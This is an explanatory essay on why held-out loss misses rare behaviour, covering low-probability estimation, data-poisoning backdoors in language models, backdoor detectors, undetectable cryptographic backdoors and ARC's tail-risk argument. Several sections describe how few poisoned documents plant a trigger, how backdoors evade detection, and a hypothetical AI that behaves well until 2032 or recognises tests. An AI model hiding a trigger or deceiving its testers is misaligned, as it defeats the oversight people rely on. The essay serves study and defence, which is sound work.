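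Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which makes oversampling possible when the trigger is unknown. Each searches for a new input distribution q under which the target is more common, samples from it, and weights every success by p(x)/q(x), the input's original probability divided by its new one. One version changes the probability of each input token separately, using gradients to estimate how much that token raises the target's score. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

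The other two methods run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a distribution to its internal activations or scores, and extrapolate, so they don't have to find an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the model's final internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so it can combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other. With 65,536 inputs, this gives over four billion artificial vectors, and QLD counts how many of them would produce the target.

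Wu and Hilton gave an estimate q of a true probability p a penalty of p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. This penalty is larger for underestimates, at 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. The normal curve hardly improved on guessing the same constant for every target. QLD did better than the normal curve, and both importance sampling methods did better than QLD. Of those two methods, changing tokens separately worked better on the smaller models and the random walk worked better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

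The ARC team remains interested in extrapolation because searching for an input that produces a given output can fail completely. The team's example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but one can still estimate that hash's probability at 2^−256 by treating the output as random. ARC's blog post on the work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, adds that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten the team's own, but the team was more interested in extrapolation and didn't try them.

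For a backdoor, I would expect extrapolation to have a difficulty of its own.

 

If the network responds to the trigger through a mechanism that is inactive on all the sampled inputs, the activations on those inputs may not reflect that mechanism, and the estimate would then leave out the backdoor's effect. The input distribution must also give the trigger some probability. Independent draws from a list of English words might never produce a string like `<SUDO>`.

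The experiments are also far from realistic use. The models are tiny, the inputs are random strings, and the outputs are single tokens that, as Wu and Hilton point out, one could simply filter out.

### Later methods

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models and inputs. They object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The adjustment avoided an infinite penalty for the many estimates that were exactly zero. Without it, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest targets because it found no input that produced them, while QLD's estimates were generally too high, most of all for the rarest targets.

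Their own method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of activations pass the first threshold, and a tenth of those that pass each threshold also pass the next, nine steps are enough to reach a probability of one in a billion. At each step, the method discards the activations below the threshold, copies the rest and moves the copies around at random. It had less bias than QLD, and did better on all three models when overestimates and underestimates were weighted equally on a logarithmic scale. QLD did better when underestimates were penalised heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates, so someone auditing a model for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it. The new method also relies on a fitted distribution of activations, and some of its estimates were far too low where that distribution had the wrong tails.

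Parulekar and Liu also describe work by Wu and colleagues (2026) that estimates such probabilities without sampling, by calculating how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through the network. The method can beat random sampling on rare events, but so far only for wide networks with random, untrained weights.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) deals with whole responses instead of single tokens, treating each response as a random path built up one token at a time. One would like to concentrate on the partial responses most likely to lead to the rare event, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains why this is hard. The ideal guide is the probability that the event will occur given the text so far. Before the first token, this is the probability one is trying to estimate. Training another model to predict it is also difficult, because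 an event with probability μ occurs only about once in 1/μ ordinary responses.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the language model's internal representations, instead of a trained guide, to judge which partial responses look promising. They periodically shift the sampling budget towards those responses, while still drawing every token from the original model. On safety-related tasks, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling, including for modern large models.

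That is a much more realistic setting than four-layer transformers and random strings. But sampling many responses to a prompt only shows how the model's output varies for that prompt, and whether a backdoor activates depends on the input. If the prompt doesn't contain the trigger, even a perfect estimate of how often the model responds with gibberish would be close to zero.

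## Backdoored models measured on clean and triggered inputs

The best-measured examples of behaviour confined to rare contexts are backdoors that researchers planted on purpose. The researchers know the trigger, so they can test a model with and without it. How a backdoor affects held-out loss depends on where the held-out text comes from. Suppose a share ρ of the training data contains the trigger followed by the backdoor behaviour. The model then trains on the mixture

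(1−ρ) · clean data + ρ · backdoor data.

If developers hold out a random part of this mixture for testing, it will contain triggered passages at about the same rate, and a model that has learned the backdoor will predict them better than one that hasn't. The table compares this case with clean text and with ordinary text that quotes the trigger.

| Held-out text | What follows the trigger | Effect of the backdoor on the loss |
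|---|---|---|
| Clean data | The trigger almost never occurs | Practically none |
| Poisoned mixture | The backdoor behaviour | Slightly lower |
| Ordinary text that quotes the trigger | Ordinary text | Higher after the trigger |

By the earlier estimate, about one in a million of the training documents for Souly and colleagues' largest model contained the trigger, so a random held-out set of 204,800 documents would probably contain none. If it did contain one, the backdoored model would, if anything, have a lower loss than a clean model.

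The table assumes that the backdoor leaves all other predictions alone, which real backdoors do only approximately.

### Seventy-two models with the same trigger

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They trained each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

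The researchers tested each model on 300 clean text excerpts. By the end of training with 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the generated text by more than 200 at every model size, above the threshold of 50 for a working backdoor. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, wrote a summary that describes the curves in more detail. The approximate values below come from that summary.

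| Parameters | Poisoned share of training tokens (250 documents) | Rise in perplexity at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The smallest model had the largest poisoned share, about 20 times that of the largest model, but it had the weakest backdoor. With 500 documents, the differences between sizes mostly disappeared, and all four models ended with rises between about 355 and 460. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

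The timing also depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share. In the 600-million-parameter models, the perplexity of triggered text climbed after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the model was training on half, one or two times the standard amount of text. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models needed only about 100 to 125. The failure with 100 documents is therefore less surprising, since those runs ended at about the point where the larger models started to learn the behaviour.

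A trigger can raise perplexity before a model has learned the backdoor. Early in training, the trigger made the 600-million-parameter models write text with a perplexity of 200 to 350, which fell to between 50 and 100 before the backdoor appeared. Perhaps any unfamiliar string would have confused such poorly trained models.

Without the trigger, the perplexity of text generated by the two largest models stayed below about 30. An increase of 400 from 30 corresponds to about 2.7 nats per token. Souly and colleagues didn't report held-out loss on clean or poisoned text, so one has to estimate the effect on it.

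### Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy

For the backdoor that switches from English to German, the team measured confinement more directly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model switches language. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which it doesn't switch. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts that contain a different string that looks similar to the trigger.

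The researchers took three saved checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and trained each on a few batches of poisoned text. Accuracy on clean inputs didn't change. Accuracy on near-trigger inputs fell somewhat, so the models had learned to respond to more than the exact trigger. When they continued training one of these models on clean text, its near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while the attack success rate declined slowly. Clean training therefore weakened the backdoor but also made it more precise, which could make it harder to find.

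They found similar precision after fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on chosen examples. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. Its clean accuracy was 100% and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%. If the other 7% reflects a general response to near-triggers, ε for this backdoor should include a share of all contexts containing strings like the trigger.

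Clean accuracy is a much coarser measure than held-out loss. Suppose the original model gave German words no probability in an English text, and the poisoned model gave them a total of 0.1% at every position. The poisoned model's loss on English would be about 0.001 nats per token higher. It would write a stray German word in about a quarter of 300-token continuations, but a test that checks whether the model switched languages would probably still count most of those as English.

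### How much of the loss came from poisoned text

The gibberish in the poisoned documents consisted of random tokens from a vocabulary of about 200,000. Guessing uniformly among that many tokens costs ln 200,000, or 12.2 nats per token. If the 13-billion-parameter model had paid this on all 420,000 poisoned tokens, their contribution to its average training loss would have been

420,000 × 12.2 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00002 nats per token.

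This is less than a hundredth of the seed noise that Ajroldi and colleagues measured in a small model, and a fiftieth of the loss added by the stray German in the example above. 12.2 nats isn't a strict maximum, because a model that assigned very high probability to English would have a higher loss on the first few random tokens, but roughly doubling the figure wouldn't matter here.

Learning the backdoor could reduce the model's loss by much less still. After a few random tokens, even a model that hasn't learned the trigger will assign a high probability to more gibberish, so learning the trigger helps only with the first few tokens. By the earlier bound for mixtures, a model that gives gibberish a weight of only one in a million at the trigger, and predicts it as well as possible after recognising it, loses at most 13.8 extra nats per document. That is at most 3,450 nats for 250 documents,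 so learning the trigger would improve the average loss over 260 billion tokens by at most about 0.000000013 nats per token.

### Why the model learns it anyway

Training can reliably produce a behaviour that barely changes the total loss, because the weight ε of a rare set A affects how much the loss changes but not which predictions are best within the set. If the model's predictions on A can vary independently of its other predictions, then for any ε above zero, the total loss is lowest only when the model predicts as well as possible on A.

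An n-gram model predicts what comes after a trigger by counting what followed it in the training data. If gibberish followed the trigger all 250 times it appeared, the model predicts gibberish. Adding a trillion tokens of text without the trigger would not change those counts.

Neural networks learn through many small updates, called gradient steps, each of which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on one batch of text. In a batch of 1,000 documents, a poisoned document contributes about a thousandth of the average that determines the update, however large the whole corpus is. If the corpus becomes 20 times larger while the batch size and the number of poisoned documents stay the same, there are 20 times as many updates, but still only about 250 that include a poisoned document. A larger corpus therefore shrinks the poisoned documents' share of the average training loss without reducing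 the number of updates towards the backdoor.

The experiments mostly fit this explanation. The three Pythia checkpoints were taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of a 143,000-batch run. With the learning rate (which controls the size of each update) held constant, all three had a strong backdoor after four fully poisoned batches. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in every case. According to a formula they fitted to these results, a hundred times more data raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate by only about five. They warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one shouldn't be extrapolated far.

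The way poisoned examples are distributed across batches also matters. When the researchers put more poisoned samples into each poisoned batch, the Pythia model needed more of them in total. They hypothesise that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and that packing the same samples into fewer batches gives it fewer steps. They leave this for others to test, and expect the effect to matter little in realistic cases, where a batch would rarely contain many poisoned documents.

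Consistent with that, reducing the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. If only the total size of the updates mattered, we would expect the number to rise 16 times rather than 4.5 times, so the relationship is more complicated.

Clean examples also have more effect on a network than on an n-gram model. After fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples, the Llama backdoor had almost disappeared, even though those examples didn't show the model what to do after the trigger. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of German questions answered in English cut the success rate of the switch to German to below 30%. Updates for ordinary inputs evidently change weights that the backdoor relies on.

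The order of training matters too. For Llama, 20 poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning left a backdoor that later clean training didn't completely remove, but 20 after the clean examples were too few to create one. Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suspect the clean fine-tuning had moved the weights to a point where the behaviour was harder to learn.

### Bounds on clean and triggered error

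Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derive bounds on how well a model trained on the poisoned mixture performs on each of its two parts. They consider a classifier with two possible labels and a trigger that shifts every input by the same fixed amount. A model's risk is its expected prediction loss relative to the true probabilities, averaged over possible training sets. If R is the risk on the poisoned mixture, then

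clean risk ≤ R/(1−ρ) + C · (h/(1−ρ))^α,

backdoor risk ≤ R/ρ + C · (h/ρ)^α.

The constants C and α depend on the loss function. The quantity h measures how far the clean data spread in the direction of the trigger, and is small when the trigger moves inputs well away from the clean ones.

The terms with R follow from the same argument as the bound δ/ε. The terms with h account for possible overlap between clean and triggered inputs. If the same input can occur as a clean example with one label and as a triggered example with another, the best prediction for the mixture is a compromise that is wrong for both. Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that enough overlap makes some error unavoidable. In a simulation with 100 training points, an expected 20 of them poisoned, triggers that moved the inputs further gave lower error on both clean and triggered data.

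Suppose the overlap is negligible and the model's risk on the mixture is 0.001. The bounds then give the following.

| Poisoned share ρ | Clean risk, at most | Backdoor risk, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0011 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.00101 | 0.1 |
| 0.00016% | 0.001000002 | 625 |

As poisoned data gets rarer, the theorem's guarantee for clean data gets stronger, but its guarantee that the backdoor works gets weaker. In the last row, the backdoor guarantee is useless for any measure of error that can't exceed 1. So the theorem explains why a rare backdoor needn't harm clean performance, but not why 250 documents are enough to create one. Wang and colleagues leave open when a backdoor can succeed as ρ approaches zero, and conjecture that the answer depends on both the data and the learning algorithm.

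The results also don't apply directly to language models. They cover KL divergence only when all probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1, whereas a language model gives most tokens a probability close to zero. An extension to generative models covers only the special case where the clean inputs don't vary at all in the trigger's direction.

### A distance that depends only on triggered inputs

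Another approach compares the clean and backdoored tasks before any model has learned them. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a task by the joint distribution of its inputs and outputs, and defines backdoor distance as the total variation distance between the two tasks' distributions.

They prove that the distance depends only on inputs with the trigger, if these inputs are at least as common in the backdoor distribution as in ordinary data. The backdoor distribution gives triggered inputs extra weight, so all other inputs must become slightly less probable to keep the total at 1. Total variation distance is the sum of all the increases in probability from one distribution to the other, and only triggered inputs become more probable.

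For example, suppose the trigger never occurs in ordinary data and appears in 1% of the backdoor distribution. Every ordinary input then keeps 99% of its original probability, the triggered inputs have a total probability of 0.01, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.01. Someone shown a single example could guess which distribution it came from barely better than chance.

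Tang and colleagues report that backdoors with a smaller distance are harder to detect, based on six detection methods and four image datasets. Making the poison rarer reduces the distance but also weakens the backdoor. With BadNets, an early attack on image classifiers, the success rate fell from 99.97% to 38.85% when the number of poisoned images for one class of 5,000 pictures dropped from 500 to 25. The size of the dataset was fixed, so the number and share of poisoned images fell together. The result therefore fits the findings of Souly and colleagues as well as it fits the idea that the share matters.

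The theorem is about an ideal backdoor, which changes a model's outputs only on inputs that contain the trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on finding backdoors in trained models run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. They note that a real backdoor may also change the outputs on some inputs without the trigger, which they call side-effect inputs. To cover real models, they expand the set of triggered inputs to include every input on which the backdoored and benign models disagree. The theorem still holds for this larger set, but we can conclude little from it about whether the changed behaviour is confined to rare inputs, because we no longer know how common the inputs in the set are.

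### Side effects on inputs without the trigger

Fine-tuning had clear side effects in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. They put 100 questions from each of several tests to three versions of Llama. One test, XSTest, consists of harmless requests that sound harmful, and a good model should answer them.

| Model | Correct on ARC-Easy (science questions) | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95% | 6% |
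| Fine-tuned without poison | 50% | 29% |
| Fine-tuned with poison | 75% | 39% |

Both fine-tuned models did much worse than the original, partly because they often failed to answer in the required format. The poisoned model was more accurate than the unpoisoned one, which the researchers think may be due to its more varied training data. With only 100 questions, the ten-point difference in refusals could easily be chance. The two training sets also differed in more than the trigger, so the table can't isolate the effect of the backdoor. It does show that behaviour on ordinary inputs can change far more than it would if the change were confined to the trigger. Pretraining on a little poisoned text seems to have had much smaller effects, since the Pythia model's test scores barely changed.

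BAIT, a detector from the TrojAI programme, provides more specific evidence of spillover. It looks for backdoors that make a language model produce one particular sentence, and it doesn't need the trigger to find them. It adds a candidate word to the end of each of several ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same words regardless of the prompt. In a backdoored model, the first word of the planted sentence is often enough to make the rest likely, because the model has learned the sentence as well as its connection to the trigger.

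Reese and colleagues report that the BAIT detector had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, about half of them backdoored, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from other uses. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5. In TrojAI's tests on language models, BAIT scored 1.00.

This matters for the size of ε. One of the planted sentences was "Michael! He is the best!" If the backdoored model also predicts the rest of that sentence after "Michael" in ordinary text, then A includes many contexts that end in "Michael", which are far more common than the trigger. The effect on clean loss might still be small, and it might not occur at all in running text, since BAIT works with the prompts of a chat model. In at least some cases, the models were also more heavily poisoned than those of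 Souly and colleagues, with the trigger in 10% of the fine-tuning examples. A backdoor that produces random gibberish has no fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

Some TrojAI teams looked for backdoors by searching the weights for statistical anomalies, without running the models. This worked best on small models when the teams had reference models to compare against. A backdoor can therefore leave traces in the weights even if the model's accuracy on clean inputs looks normal. In large models, however, the traces became statistically insignificant. Reese and colleagues consider detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem despite BAIT's scores, since a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

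They also found that models can develop similar weaknesses without any tampering. For instance, a classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass. A tester who finds a strange response to some rare input can't conclude from this alone that someone planted it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Detectors like BAIT work because the backdoors they look for leave traces, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a backdoor need not leave any. Its example is a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications, but this check will miss wrong decisions on inputs that are rare in the data. The company could then secretly sell applicants a small change to their application that guarantees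 approval.

The paper's most general theorem concerns testers who can submit inputs to a model and see the outputs, but can't look inside. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on this assumption, although nobody has proved it. If it holds, anyone who trains a classifier can add a backdoor such that no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ.

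The proof uses digital signatures. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, which is infeasible to produce without the key. Seeing other people's triggered inputs doesn't help, because a signature for one input doesn't work for another.

This is a much stronger obstacle than the statistical ones. A larger test set would eventually contain an ordinary trigger, and a tester could find one sooner by choosing inputs cleverly, but clever choices don't help here. It also follows that the rare set must have negligible probability under the data distribution, since otherwise drawing held-out examples at random would be an efficient way to find a triggered input. The backdoored classifier's expected error on clean data is therefore practically equal to the original's.

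Someone who can inspect the model may still notice that it contains a procedure for checking signatures, because the construction does not hide it. They would know that something was wrong, but they couldn't find an input that activates the backdoor.

For some simple models, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even full access to the weights and the training data doesn't reveal whether there is a backdoor. One result covers random Fourier features, a method in which a network's first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a standard type of artificial neuron, and assumes that a problem called sparse PCA is hard. In both cases, the attacker hides the backdoor in the random numbers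 and does the rest of the training normally.

Language models don't fit this description, because training adjusts all of their layers. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor invisible in the weights could survive further training by gradient descent. For signature-based backdoors, it proves that one can rebuild any network at a similar size so that it computes the same function but gradient descent doesn't change its weights. Further training on clean data, which gradually erased the backdoors of Souly and colleagues, would have no effect on such a network.

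## What happens when the rare context becomes common in use

A rare context has little effect on held-out loss because it makes up little of the test data. The same context may be much more common in use, because the people using the model supply the contexts. A has probability u(A) under the distribution u of contexts in use. If the text that follows each context stays the same, a change confined to A raises the average loss in use by u(A) times the average increase on A. The unhedged trigger in the million-document example added 10 nats to one token in ten million. If half of all tokens in use had such contexts, the loss would rise by 5 nats per token.

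### Limits on how common A can become

How far u(A) can rise above ε depends on how much u differs from p. Let w(c) = u(c)/p(c), the number of times more common a context c is in use than in the test data. If no context has a ratio above W, then

u(A) = Σ w(c)·p(c) ≤ W·ε,

where the sum runs over the contexts in A. The same assumption limits the model's excess loss in use to W·δ, because KL divergence is never negative, provided that the true next-token probabilities haven't changed. With δ = 0.01 and W = 1,000, that limit is 10 nats per token.

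A single context with a huge ratio makes W huge, even if the context hardly matters. The χ²-divergence avoids this by averaging over contexts. It is the mean squared deviation of w from 1 under p, which equals E[w²] − 1. Let 1_A be 1 for contexts in A and 0 for all others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

u(A) = E[w·1_A] ≤ √( E[w²]·E[1_A] ) = √( ε·(1+χ²) ).

One can also use the KL divergence from u to p, which here compares two distributions of contexts, not two sets of predictions. Sorting contexts into those in A and those outside it can't increase the divergence. With a = u(A), this gives

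KL(u‖p) ≥ a·ln(a/ε) + (1−a)·ln((1−a)/(1−ε)) ≥ a·ln(1/ε) − ln 2.

The last step holds because a·ln a + (1−a)·ln(1−a) is never below −ln 2. Rearranging,

u(A) ≤ ( KL(u‖p) + ln 2 ) / ln(1/ε).

When ε = 0.000001, A makes up at most 0.1% of use if no context is more than 1,000 times likelier in use than in the held-out data. For A to make up half of use, the KL divergence must be at least 6.2 nats. The χ² and KL formulas are loose for small shifts. Even with no shift, their upper bounds on A's share are 0.1% and 5%, respectively. The table therefore gives the exact minimum shift for each share, which comes from raising the probability of every context in A by the same factor and scaling down the rest.

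| Share of use in A | Largest ratio W, at least | χ², at least | KL in nats, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 250,000 | 6.2 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 |

A KL of 6.2 nats is small for a long context. Over 1,000 tokens, it is 0.0062 nats per token. Kishino and colleagues found a median divergence between a model and its fine-tuned version that comes to about 280 nats on a text of 1,000 bytes. Chat prompts probably differ from web text by at least as much, in which case the KL limit is far above 1 and doesn't constrain how common A is. The shift could still leave A as rare as before, since people can write in a very different style without typing a particular string.

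All three measures are infinite if some contexts in use never occur under p, even when the two distributions are nearly the same. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a kind absent from the test data and the rest follow p. The total variation distance is then at most 0.0001, so u(A) can't exceed ε + 0.0001. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, similarly note that χ² can be infinite when the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, is small.

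None of these quantities is easy to measure. To check W, for instance, a developer would need the probability of every context in A under both distributions, but a sample of ordinary queries may contain no context from A.

### Someone who knows the trigger

A user who knows the trigger can put it in every prompt. For that user, u(A) = 1, so the table's last row applies. The ratio W is then at least 1/ε, and the limit W·ε is at least 1.

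The shift across all users can still be tiny. If one person sends ten triggered prompts on a day when everyone else sends a billion ordinary ones, the share of triggered prompts rises by one in a hundred million. A developer who monitored the overall distribution of prompts would see practically no change, yet the backdoor would work for that person nearly every time. So even a correct limit on typical shift gives no protection here. In the bank example of Goldwasser and colleagues, the applicants who paid for the secret change would get their loans no matter how rare such applications were.

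### A billion queries a day

Even if use follows exactly the same distribution as the test data, a popular service receives many more inputs than any test contains. Suppose it answers a billion queries a day, a round number chosen for illustration, and one in a million falls in A. The expected number of such queries is

1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000 a day,

with no shift and no attacker. A clean test doesn't rule this out. The 204,800 test sequences in the earlier example could all lack the trigger while its true frequency was one in 68,000. At that rate, a billion similar queries would include about 14,700 with the trigger.

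The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that an AI system typically spends more time in use than in training. A constant probability of catastrophe could therefore be too low to show up in training but high enough to make a catastrophe likely eventually. For example, a model that fails at random on seven inputs in a billion has a 99.3% chance of passing a test of a million inputs. Over a billion queries, it has a 99.9% chance of failing at least once.

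### What each occurrence costs

The importance of a thousand failures a day depends on what the failures are, but log loss doesn't account for this. If a model gives a digit too little probability, the loss is the same whether the digit is part of a football score or a drug dose.

Suppose one failure costs a cent and occurs on one query in ten, while another costs a million dollars and occurs on one query in a billion. Both cost a tenth of a cent per query on average. But if each failure adds 10 nats to the loss on a single token in a 1,000-token text, the first raises the expected loss by 0.001 nats per token and the second by 10⁻¹¹, which is 100 million times less.

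One could weight each failure's loss by the harm it causes before averaging, but this requires knowing which contexts lead to serious harm. A single very harmful failure would also dominate the average, so the test set would have to include it. And averaging makes little sense for some harms. The Alignment Research Center reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur, such as destroying all life on Earth. By that definition, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic.

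### Contexts that the model writes itself

A context can also become common without any change in what users ask, because a model's own mistakes can lead it into text that people hardly ever write. If a model has a 0.1% chance per token of entering A, then 63% of its 1,000-token responses will enter A, however small ε is.

This problem also arises in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert's decisions. A program that learns to drive from a good driver sees few examples of a car heading off the road. After one small steering error, it may be in a situation it knows little about, and steer worse. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that such errors can compound. Their bound on how much worse the program can do than the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

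To see where the square comes from, suppose the program errs at an average rate r in the situations the expert gets into, over a task of T steps. In the worst case, one error ruins every later step. The chance of at least one error during the task is at most T·r, and the first error can spoil at most T steps, so the expected number of bad steps is at most T²·r. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state this theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and note that for some problems the number of bad steps does grow quadratically. With r = 0.001 and T = 100, isolated errors would spoil 0.1 steps on average. If the first error ruins everything after it, the average is 4.9, and the bound is 10.

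Held-out loss resembles r in this respect, because it measures a model's predictions in contexts that other people wrote. Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and these answers are added to the training data. If the expert could recover from the learner's errors within a few steps, the extra cost under DAgger grows in proportion to T instead of T². A tester can similarly judge a language model on text the model has written. This won't reveal a trigger that appears in neither the prompts nor the model's outputs.

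Log loss prevents this growth better than a simple count of errors does. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use the fact that log losses summed over steps equal the log loss of the whole sequence, so training on log loss fits the distribution of whole sequences. When the expert always makes the same choice in a given situation, the probability that learner and expert ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting, because both see identical situations until they first disagree. Letting the learner take over therefore adds no extra factor of T.

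Their guarantee for such an expert is that the learner's expected total reward falls short by at most

8R · ln(2M/f) / n,

where R is the highest possible total reward, M is the number of candidate models, n is the number of demonstrations, and f is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and f = 5%, the shortfall is at most 1.4% of R, whatever the length of the task. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. Simplified tests on text generation gave broadly similar but less clear-cut results. A shortfall of 1.4% could still consist of total failure on 1.4% of runs, so the theorem is compatible with a model that fails completely after a rare trigger.

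It also assumes that one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues show that when none does, log loss can select a model much worse than the best candidate. The selected model's squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution can grow in proportion to sequence length until it reaches a constant. Any method that adds up losses token by token has this problem in the worst case. Other methods avoid it in principle, but the one the researchers describe requires too much computation to use in practice.

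In an extreme case, a single rare event can cause the wrong choice. If a candidate predicts all text perfectly, except that it gives zero probability to a word that appears in one document in a million, its expected loss is infinite, so selecting by log loss favours a candidate that guesses uniformly. The floors on probability described earlier prevent such failures, which Rohatgi and colleagues regard as trivial. Their result also covers models whose probabilities are never close to zero. No neural network matches human writing exactly, so their setting seems closer to that of language models than the one Foster and colleagues assume. However, the proof by Rohatgi and colleagues covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how much a typical language model is affected.

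### The tail-risk argument

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers the possibility that a capable AI system might deliberately behave well until it gets an opportunity to cause harm. ARC argues that training for good average performance may not control the probability of such rare but catastrophic behaviour.

Hilton (2025) gives a simple example in *Low probability estimation*. A model works out the year from each input, perhaps using the dates on news articles. Before 2032 it behaves exactly as its developers want, and from 2032 on it does something completely different. In tests on text from earlier years, this model would look the same as a harmless one. When 2032 arrives, the rare context goes from covering almost no queries to covering nearly all of them, for every user at once and without anyone having looked for a trigger.

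The argument is stronger here than for the backdoors that researchers have planted and measured. Those triggers appeared in the training data, so training directly affected what the models did after them. If no training text looks as if it comes from 2032, A has no weight in the training loss, and the model's behaviour there depends on how it generalises from other years. That doesn't make the harmful version likely, since a model could equally well carry on as before, but we can't tell which will happen from low loss on earlier text.

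Developers can use adversarial training, which means searching for bad inputs and training the model to handle them properly. ARC gives three reasons why this may not be enough: users may come across inputs that the testers never considered, they may search for harmful inputs with more resources than the testers had, and an intelligent system might recognise that it is being tested. In Hilton's example, developers change the dates on old articles, but the model might still detect the test if other details didn't fit the new dates.

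ARC would therefore like to estimate the probability of catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. A deceptive model would presumably sometimes misjudge its situation and act too early. Its estimated probability of catastrophe on test inputs would then be tiny but still much higher than a harmless model's. Hilton suggests generating articles about 2032 with randomised details, such as the president's name, in the hope that at least a few combinations would convince the model, though the tester wouldn't have to know which ones.

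This requires a program that recognises catastrophic outputs, and ARC says it doesn't know how to build a good enough one. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system check the stronger one's proposals, giving the checker more time and letting it ask questions. A small chance of spotting each catastrophe would be enough to tell deceptive models from harmless ones. If the checker had no chance of recognising some kinds of catastrophe, and the stronger system could identify them, the estimate would miss them. False alarms are also a problem because they could be more common than a deceptive model's mistakes.

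ARC also concedes that an estimate for one distribution of inputs may be a poor guide to what happens in use. Adding noise to the training inputs would cover more cases, but many of them would be unrealistic. And if a system expects a particular input that the testers don't know about or can't produce, they can't determine what it will do when it gets that input. A critique by a former ARC researcher, also called *Low Probability Estimation*, describes a cue of this kind that it credits to ARC's founder, Paul Christiano. A model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but testers can't write them down. Any distribution of inputs they construct will give the correct factors an astronomically small probability. The researcher expects that people will eventually have enough computing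 power to find them.

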